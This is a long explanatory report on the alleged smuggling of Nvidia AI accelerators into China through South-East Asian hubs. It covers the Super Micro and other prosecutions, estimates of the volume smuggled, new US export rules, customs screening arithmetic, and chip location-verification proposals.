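The goods then leave the United States for a country where, until recently, they needed no licence. In a Los Angeles case, a small California company, ALX Solutions, made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other people's goods and has no use for an accelerator, so when one is named as the recipient, there is reason to ask who the real customer is. But many honest exporters also ship through forwarders, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the paperwork in this case appeared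 valid when the goods left.

Smugglers usually hide what the boxes contain at some point. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a logistics company moved servers into unmarked boxes in South-East Asia. In a Houston case, workers allegedly disguised the goods earlier, in American warehouses, by replacing the labels of Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

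The court records give the least detail about the last leg, the crossing into China. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case refer to encrypted messages about where in China to deliver the servers, but they don't say in their public summary whether the servers went by air, sea or road. A customs officer at the hub would have seen a lawful product leaving on behalf of its lawful owner. To recognise a violation, the officer would have needed to know what was in the unmarked box, who was going to receive it and what American law required.

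A smuggled accelerator's papers can be accurate about the product, the price and the first destination, and false only about who will use it. North Korean arms smugglers also forged papers, but their cargo was illegal from the moment it left port.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to Supermicro with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro (2026) said it was not a defendant, and that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a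 contractor.

The buyer was a South-East Asian firm identified only as Company-1 in the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order and helped them produce documents presenting Company-1 as the user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its own facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked and shipped to China.

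According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China. They allege a scheme covering the purchases as a whole, but do not claim in their public summary that every server reached China.

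Planned US export restrictions may explain the timing of the $510 million. In January 2025 the US government announced new restrictions on chip exports, due to start on 13 May. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message in which Liaw told a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" If the allegation is right, the advance notice led the smugglers to speed up their shipments. The government withdrew the restrictions just before they took effect.

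Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious well before the arrests. Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million of purchases, and its orders then grew quickly. Compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and Chang helped to produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. He also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor for the first audit, in late 2024.

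A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then the real servers had gone, so Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 people, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. He later told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly, with 2,107 units counted in three warehouses. Prosecutors say Super Micro's compliance employee was elsewhere during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

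The audit's count should have looked too low even if every box had been real. At a rough price of $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000 servers, about four times the audit's count. The audit may have covered only some of the orders, and some servers may have cost more. Company-1 could also have said that the rest were already running in a data centre, and the false leases would have supported that.

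The US Department of Commerce sent its own officer in December 2025 for an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to prepare for the visit, loosening labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto dummies and boxes. During the visit, Sun allegedly called himself "Michael" and answered the officer's questions as if he worked for Company-1's law firm. It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors had the footage as evidence by the time of the indictment three months later.

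Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including the three conspiracies in the March indictment. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

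The other two defendants have not admitted guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. The guilty plea makes it very likely that a diversion scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove who directed it.

Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Its goods had gone there six times between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai, a trading hub. The route alleged now is much the same, but runs through South-East Asia instead of the United Arab Emirates. The criminal fine and two civil penalties in the earlier case totalled about $455,000, according to Gerut's figures. Prosecutors named neither Liaw nor the other founders in that case.

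### Houston, Tampa and the other cases

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, reports that Hsu sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia and that prosecutors believe roughly $50 million worth reached China, less than a third of the total.

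Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over the scheme. Gong allegedly ran the relabelling. Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After US authorities detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed what story might get them released.

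Prosecutors in the Tampa case allege that the smuggling ran through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023 to November 2025. They describe four exports. The first two delivered 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

In the newest American case, which is larger, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, in early October 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that he is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers with controlled Nvidia components.

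Governments in Asia have also brought cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that went on to Malaysia. Singapore charged them with fraud rather than smuggling because it was enforcing its own law, under which the alleged lie to a supplier was an offence wherever the servers ended up.

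Megaspeed, a Singapore company that used to belong to a Chinese games firm, is an even bigger buyer. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that the US Department of Commerce was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Singapore's police said they were investigating too. Nvidia said it had visited the company's sites and found no sign of diversion. The Super Micro allegations make such visits less reassuring, but they are not evidence against Megaspeed. A company may also rent Chinese customers computing time in a Malaysian data centre without sending any chips to China, which is different from smuggling.

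| Case | Scale | Route | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | United States, Taiwan, South-East Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| Houston | $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million reached China | United States, Singapore and Malaysia, China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; charges against two others |
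| Tampa | 400 chips allegedly delivered; two further exports stopped | United States, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Charges against four people in November 2025 |
| Los Angeles | At least 21 shipments; tens of millions of dollars | United States, Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly to China | Charges against two people in August 2025 |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | United States to China | Charges in October 2026 |
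| Keelung | 74 of 130 servers allegedly delivered | Into China | Indictment of nine people in August 2026 |

### Who found the shipments

Customs inspections at the hubs play almost no part in these accounts, and none of the cases is reported to have begun with a routine check in Singapore or Malaysia. The North Korean seizures generally did not begin with routine checks either, but a tip often led officials to a port while the arms were still on board. In the accelerator cases, investigators have mostly reconstructed the deliveries after the goods were gone.

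The Houston case comes closest to an interception in transit. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that officials seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 and that an undercover agent saw workers relabelling goods in a New Jersey warehouse. Stopping the two exports in Tampa was a similar success for law enforcement. The Atlanta shipment, at least, was still in the United States, so officials could apply American export law without having to persuade another government to act.

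Payments gave investigators some of their best evidence. ALX Solutions received no money from the companies in Singapore and Malaysia to which it was supposedly exporting. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including a Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the Tampa defendants allegedly received $3.89 million. It is easier to put a false name on a box than to hide who paid for the goods, because somebody has to move millions of dollars to the seller and banks keep records.

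Investigators also got evidence from phones. They searched the ALX office and found messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia. Much of the Super Micro indictment also relies on messages between the defendants. In March 2025 a Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news report about chip smugglers and said he was very concerned. When a broker sent Liaw another in August, he replied with a row of crying faces. Such messages are valuable because they show what people knew. Finding a server in China would show that somebody had diverted it, but not whether the manufacturer's staff had been part of the plan.

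An anonymous tip started the fraud investigation in Singapore, much as a shipping company's warning reportedly led to the seizure of the *Westerhever*. Super Micro's compliance team placed holds on the orders, but senior colleagues allegedly got the holds lifted.

Like the list of ship seizures, these cases are a poor sample of the trade. Nearly all come from American prosecutors, who can most easily reach suspects, sellers and banks in the United States. A smuggler who buys second-hand servers from a lawful owner in Malaysia and pays in yuan would leave far less evidence for them to find.

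### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They inferred this from press investigations and other public evidence because nobody publishes a count. The top of their range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

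The later court cases provide a check on the low estimate. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. If a server with eight accelerators costs between $300,000 and $500,000, depending on the model, that shipment would have contained roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. One group of smugglers would have moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the low estimate gives for all smuggling in 2024. Smuggling may have grown after 2024, and the rush to beat the May deadline made those weeks unusual. Still, if the allegation is true, a figure near 10,000 a year looks too low for 2025.

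The court cases give a rough lower bound on the trade. The amounts that prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro, Houston and Lui cases total about $860 million, or about $2.85 billion if all of Company-1's purchases went there too. The median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, which would cost about $5.3 billion in eight-chip servers at $300,000 per server. Several years of prosecutions therefore cover between a sixth and a half of the amount implied for 2024 alone. The comparison is crude, because the periods differ and most of the money is still an allegation, but it suggests that the median is plausible and that much of the trade has not reached a court.

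Trade statistics can be a badly misleading measure of smuggling. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent of it there. Most of the gap exists because multinational companies legitimately use Singapore offices to pay for equipment that they install elsewhere. Treating all those sales as suspicious would overstate smuggling many times over.

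A better approach would compare the chips delivered to a country with the capacity of its data centres. Accelerators use a lot of electricity, so a country that imports far more than its data centres can power is probably re-exporting some or keeping them in storage. The alleged false leases in the Super Micro case were meant to defeat this sort of check on a single customer. Such leases would be less effective against a national comparison based on electricity supply, but that comparison would miss smuggling that is small relative to a country's lawful imports.

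### Ten pallets against a shipload of coal

The *Wise Honest*, a ship 177 metres long, was carrying about 25,000 tons of coal worth about $3 million. Ten accelerator servers at $300,000 each are worth the same. Nvidia lists the packed weight of its own server with eight H100 chips at about 170 kilograms, so ten of them weigh about 1.7 tons. They would fit in a single 20-foot shipping container with one server to a pallet.

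| Cargo | Weight | Approximate value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal on the *Wise Honest* | 25,000 tons | $3 million | $0.12 |
| One packed server with eight H100 chips | 170 kg | $300,000 | $1,760 |
| Ten such servers | 1.7 tons | $3 million | $1,760 |

The server is worth almost 15,000 times as much as the coal by weight. Server prices vary with the model and the date, and buyers in China may pay a large premium, but no reasonable change in price would bring the two cargoes close in value by weight.

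Smugglers can afford to send AI servers by air because the servers are worth so much per kilogram. If air freight costs $5 a kilogram, sending one server costs $850, less than 0.3 per cent of its price. Even at four times that rate, it would cost little more than 1 per cent. Flying 25,000 tonnes of coal at $5 a kilogram would cost $125 million, about forty times the coal's value. North Korea's coal exporters therefore have to use ships, which satellites can photograph and ports can hold. A server smuggler can choose among airlines, lorries and container lines, and change route after a single problem.

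A large cargo plane can lift about 100 tons, the weight of nearly 600 servers. Those servers would be worth about $176 million, as much as the coal from almost 60 voyages of the *Wise Honest*. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro allegation would have weighed less than 300 tons. Smugglers can also spread servers over many ordinary flights, where a few pallets of computer equipment attract no attention.

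Servers are still easier to find than missile chips. One packed server probably weighs more than all the foreign electronics in 100 North Korean missiles, and an inspector who opens the crate can identify the server by looking up the model on its label. Smugglers can reduce the risk of detection by shipping the accelerators without the server. An accelerator card can sell for about $30,000 and weighs a kilogram or two, so a courier could carry several in a suitcase. But taking servers apart and rebuilding them takes time and skilled labour, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly preferred to send whole machines in plain boxes.

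Inspectors have difficulty choosing which crates to open. At eight to a server, 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers weighing about 3,000 tons. Singapore's Changi airport alone handles about 2 million tons of freight a year. Even if all those servers passed through Changi in one year, officials inspecting cargo at random would have to open more than 600 tons for each ton of smuggled servers they found. They would still have to work out that the servers were going to China.

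## Which interdiction methods would work for AI accelerators

A customs officer at Changi Airport who finds smuggled goods still needs a legal basis to seize them. For a North Korean missile part, the Security Council's ban is enough, because it applies in every country. The Council's closest equivalent for accelerators is its 2017 ban on machinery and electrical equipment, which covers a server only if it is going to North Korea. The Council will not restrict supplies to China while China has a veto. That leaves national export controls, mostly American ones, which customs officers in other countries can enforce only as far as local law allows.

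### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, sellers needed no American licence to supply most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia. The main exception was for buyers with Chinese owners. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. A smuggler could get round that by ordering in a local firm's name.

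Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to export or re-export advanced accelerators to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them to a new holder inside one of those countries. The bureau chose the five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

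The rule brings the first sale under review. The South-East Asian buyer in the Super Micro case would have needed a licence before receiving its first server, and officials could have asked about its customers and premises while the goods were still in American hands. The rule also covers a second-hand sale between two Malaysian firms, but American officials will rarely learn of such a sale unless somebody reports it.

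Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports. This spares American cloud companies with data centres in the region. It may also attract smugglers, since the alleged front company in the Tampa case was American. How well the exemption keeps smugglers out will depend largely on whether officials read the reports closely enough to tell a real head office from a rented address.

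The rule also restricts remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that the accelerators will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites. Those already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

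This second part could make smuggling worse. A Chinese company that could lawfully rent computing time in Malaysia had less reason to pay a premium for smuggled servers. If rentals become scarce, some of these companies may buy smuggled servers instead. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured the effect.

The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. No Security Council resolution set a comparable penalty for ports that failed to inspect North Korean cargo. The hubs have reason to take the threat seriously because they want the chips for their own data centres.

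Critics have questioned the evidence for the rule and the haste with which it was issued. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the bureau gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice and does not show how much diversion it could have stopped by enforcing the existing controls better. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau skipped the usual notice and comment before issuing the rule, though it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. These criticisms don't show that licensing is the wrong tool, but a licence office is easier to deceive when it works in a hurry.

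### What officers in Singapore and Malaysia can stop

Singapore says it enforces multilateral export controls and has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act lets officers stop listed military and dual-use goods, on export or in transit, as well as unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction. The list follows the multilateral regimes, which do not include the American thresholds for accelerators. Some large servers may meet an older entry for high-performance computers, in which case the exporter needs a permit.

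Otherwise, Singapore's officers rely on general offences such as false customs declarations and fraud, the charge its prosecutors brought in 2025. An exporter who describes the goods accurately and lies to nobody in Singapore may have broken no Singaporean law, even if the sale is a crime in the United States.

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that after the American rule came out, Singapore's government said it does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Singapore's ministries are consulting companies and the American authorities and looking for ways to keep Singaporean businesses supplied. Neither statement gives customs officers new powers.

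Malaysia requires no licence to import accelerators, but since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The trade ministry based the requirement on the Strategic Trade Act, applied it to transit and transshipment as well as exports, and told traders to give 30 days' notice.

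The permit rule lets Malaysian officers hold, under Malaysian law, a crate of American accelerators that is leaving the country without a permit. They don't have to find out who will use the servers in China or what American law says about them.

Malaysia's permit rule is hard to enforce because officials don't know which chips came in. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He has asked Washington for a list of importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Without import records, officials can't tell when a company that received 500 servers has only 300 left, and the permit rule catches only exporters who declare the goods or whose crates somebody opens.

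Malaysia could build part of the list itself. It plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and could also ask them which AI chips they hold. This would still miss servers that a trading company keeps in a warehouse. Teoh also notes that Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users.

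### The North Korea methods, one at a time

| Method | Value against accelerator smuggling | Nearest workable form |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting all cargo linked to one destination | Low | An exit permit for every accelerator |
| Inspecting on reasonable grounds | High where local law makes the shipment an offence | Searching a named forwarder or warehouse |
| Boarding with flag-state consent | Almost none | Asking the next port or airport to hold a crate |
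| Impounding the carrier | Very low | Seizing the servers and penalising the forwarder |
| Patrols at sea | None | Visits to data centres |
| Information requests between states | High, but governments have used them poorly | Named offices, deadlines and shared serial numbers |
| Listing firms | High for established firms, low for shell companies | Listing the owners and their other companies |

**Universal inspection.** The 2016 duty to inspect all North Korean cargo was manageable because North Korea trades so little and the Security Council had banned most of that trade. China is the largest trading partner of both Singapore and Malaysia, and electronics make up much of that trade. Opening every China-bound crate would bring both countries' ports to a halt, and smugglers could avoid inspection by declaring Thailand or Vietnam as the destination.

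Even a shipment of accelerators openly bound for China may be legal. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license some models, including Nvidia's H200, case by case for export from its own territory to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule in the Federal Register caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that its maker ships to customers for use in the United States. An officer in Singapore who finds H200s in transit to Shenzhen would have to ask Washington whether anyone holds a licence for them. Malaysia's permit is a better form of universal inspection because it applies to the product regardless of its declared destination.

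Of the methods used against North Korea, inspection on reasonable grounds carries over most easily to AI accelerators. A tip about a particular warehouse is as useful for finding servers as it was for finding grenades, and officers need only suspect an offence under their own country's law.

It also lets reluctant governments make the excuse that they have received no credible information, as they could under the 2013 resolution on North Korea. On 10 November 2026, days before the American rule, Johari said Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix, the local arm of the Singapore company Megaspeed, because it had no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that three days later Johari's ministry said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any of its chips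 had left the country. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

**Flag-state consent.** Navies asked flag states for consent to board because a suspect ship might never call at a port where anyone would search it. A container of servers normally travels on a scheduled service whose ports are published. Sailors who boarded the ship at sea would probably find the container under several others and have no crane to move them. The agreements that speed up consent do not cover accelerators, and nobody can board an aircraft in flight. It is easier to ask the carrier, or customs at the next stop, to hold the shipment.

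**Impounding the carrier.** Impounding ships under paragraph 9 of resolution 2397 hurt smugglers because the *Courageous* and the *Prada* were working for them. An airline that carries ten pallets of disguised servers among 90 tons of other freight usually doesn't know what they are. Impounding the plane would punish the airline and hundreds of honest customers without stopping the smuggler, who would book another flight.

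The servers are worth seizing because each costs about $300,000. Civil forfeiture, which the United States used to take the *Wise Honest*, suits them well because the government can sell them for far more than an old freighter. American prosecutors need a link to American law, and the export controls provide one for American-made servers wherever they are. But prosecutors also need the hub's government to hand over the servers.

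**Patrols at sea.** Naval patrols would have no ship-to-ship transfers to look for, because smugglers can move servers through ordinary freight terminals. The satellites that photographed coal in an open hold can't see inside a terminal.

**Information requests.** Resolution 2397 obliges states to answer requests about North Korean cargo, but no such rule covers accelerators, and each government in the Megaspeed affair has been waiting for another. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the next day that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to his government, but that it would cooperate if they did.

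The FBI asked Indonesia for help tracing Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought, and Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without the accelerators, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips. The raid came too late to recover them, but it showed investigators a specific place where the paper trail was false.

Naming the responsible offices and setting deadlines, as the American boarding agreements do, would make requests faster. An agreement on accelerators could allow a day or two, since a crate in a bonded warehouse is easier to hold than a ship under way. The United States may want to move slowly to protect a criminal investigation or a company's trade secrets, but it could send a list of serial numbers to look out for without saying why.

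**Listing firms.** The United States can put a company on its Entity List, which bars others from supplying it with American goods without a licence. Other governments cannot delay a listing, as members of the 1718 Committee can when the committee considers listing a ship. The listing binds only people within reach of American law, but other governments may help. Malaysia, for example, has asked its data centres to avoid the blacklisted Megaspeed companies.

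Shell companies limit the value of any list because a new company takes only a few days and a small fee to set up, whereas giving a ship a new identity can require a shipyard. Listing works better against firms with something to lose. A data centre that costs hundreds of millions of dollars needs lenders, unlike a two-person trading company, and a Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

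### A screening calculation

If Singapore customs tried to find smuggled servers by scanning all air freight at Changi, it would have to scan about 2 million consignments a year, assuming an average weight of one ton. If 200 of those consignments each contained ten smuggled servers, they would hold 16,000 accelerators worth about $600 million, which would be a large smuggling operation.

If the scanner flags 90 per cent of the illicit consignments and 1 per cent of the others, it finds 180 of the 200 and raises 19,998 false alarms. Officers then have to open about 112 consignments for each illicit one they find.

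In general, if N is the number of consignments, k the number of illicit ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

alarms per true find = 1 + (f ÷ d) × (N − k) ÷ k

Because k is tiny compared with N, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even if the scanner detected every smuggled consignment, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still mean that officers opened 101 consignments per find. That rate is optimistic, because Changi handles a lot of lawful computer equipment that looks much the same on a scan. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, officers would open more than 1,100 consignments per find, or about 550 a day.

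Suppose a bank reports that a Hong Kong company has been paying for goods that one freight forwarder ships elsewhere. The forwarder handled 500 consignments that year, 20 of them illicit. Officers use the same scanner, with the worse false-alarm rate.

| | Consignments | Illicit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True finds | False alarms | Alarms per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All air freight, good scanner | 2,000,000 | 200 | 90% | 1% | 180 | 19,998 | 112 |
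| All air freight, realistic scanner | 2,000,000 | 200 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 199,980 | 1,112 |
| One forwarder, after a tip | 500 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 48 | 3.7 |

The tip improves the result 300-fold without better equipment, because it raises the share of illicit consignments from one in 10,000 to one in 25. If four out of five tips led to innocent forwarders of the same size, officers would face another 200 false alarms but would still open only about 15 consignments per find.

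The problem would be worse at Singapore's seaport, which handled more than 41 million standard containers in 2024. If the same 200 consignments were spread among that many containers, the realistic scanner would raise nearly 23,000 alarms for each consignment it found.

All these figures overstate the effectiveness of inspection, because they count a find as soon as the officer sees a server. An officer who finds grenades under iron ore needs no further evidence of smuggling. But some crates of accelerators will be lawful shipments to Japan or India, and the officer has to use the paperwork to tell them from smuggled ones. Malaysia's exit permit would settle most such cases immediately, which is a good reason for other hubs to adopt it.

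### Checking buyers and stock

Since the border is a poor place to search, governments have looked to sales before export and data centres after delivery. The November rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information on their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

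Documents from the buyer prove little, as the allegedly false leases in the Super Micro case showed. A seller can learn more from facts that the buyer does not control. It can check whether the company that pays for the servers also receives them, and ask the electricity supplier how much power the site has. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 8,000 or more servers that $2.5 billion would buy need at least 80 megawatts before cooling. A landlord cannot fake a power connection of that size, which is about 6 per cent of Malaysia's entire data-centre capacity of 1.4 gigawatts.

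The seller also has a reason not to check the buyer too closely, because refusing an order loses revenue. Buyer checks therefore work better when someone outside the sales chain can see the results, as a licence application allows.

A register of serial numbers would help officials track the goods afterwards. The manufacturer would record each accelerator and its first owner, and every later owner would have to report a sale, as people do with cars. A Malaysian officer could then look up a server found at the airport and learn who was supposed to have it. If one turned up in China, investigators would know whom to question first. The register would also address Johari's complaint, provided that the United States or the manufacturers let Malaysia see it.

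Such a register is useful only if the numbers entered into it are accurate. The Super Micro case involved relabelled dummies, so an inspector should take the number from the working chip and ignore the sticker. Manufacturers may object that the register exposes their customer lists. They could reduce that risk by answering queries about single numbers without sharing the full list.

End-use checks test whether the goods are still at their registered location. An inspector can catch a fraud on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case by testing a random sample of the servers. If a quarter of the servers are fake and the inspector tests 20, the chance of missing all the fakes is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. If only a tenth are fake, that chance rises to 12 per cent, and the inspector would have to test 44 servers to reduce it to 1 per cent.

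The sums assume that the inspector chooses the machines and makes each one run a calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time, and that the owner has no time to borrow real servers from another site. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, discusses the second assumption in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about a bill now before Congress. The bill refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear verification, so that nobody can rearrange the site beforehand. The Super Micro allegations support this, since the brokers had time to stage the audit.

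Surprise visits need the host government's agreement. American officials have no right to enter a Malaysian data centre, so they depend on a condition in the export licence or on local officials willing to accompany them. The November rule should make this easier, because most new buyers in the five countries now need a licence, and Washington can attach such a condition to it.

### Location checks built into chips

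An accelerator could also help show where it is. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because signals can't travel faster than light, that time sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

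No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its request, the chip can be no more than 150 × t kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres, and no part of China is that close. A machine in Johor, just across the strait, could easily reply in that time.

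Slow networks add delay, so a late response doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The method can confirm that an accelerator is near its approved site but can't locate a missing one. That is enough for enforcement, because inspectors can skip a data centre whose 2,000 accelerators all respond promptly and concentrate on one where 300 have stopped responding. In the screening calculation, the checks serve as a tip about where to inspect.

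Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communications with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest data centre can use it to reassure its suppliers, but a smuggler will leave it out.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman points out that the department would choose among several options, including location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the others as facility inspections and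 company attestations. If the department chose attestations, the law would change little, because people who forge leases would also sign false attestations.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Its chances have probably improved since 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

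The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Foster has an interest in the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, Nvidia's own software strongly suggests that the basic idea is feasible, though it is harder to make the technology resist an owner who wants to defeat it.

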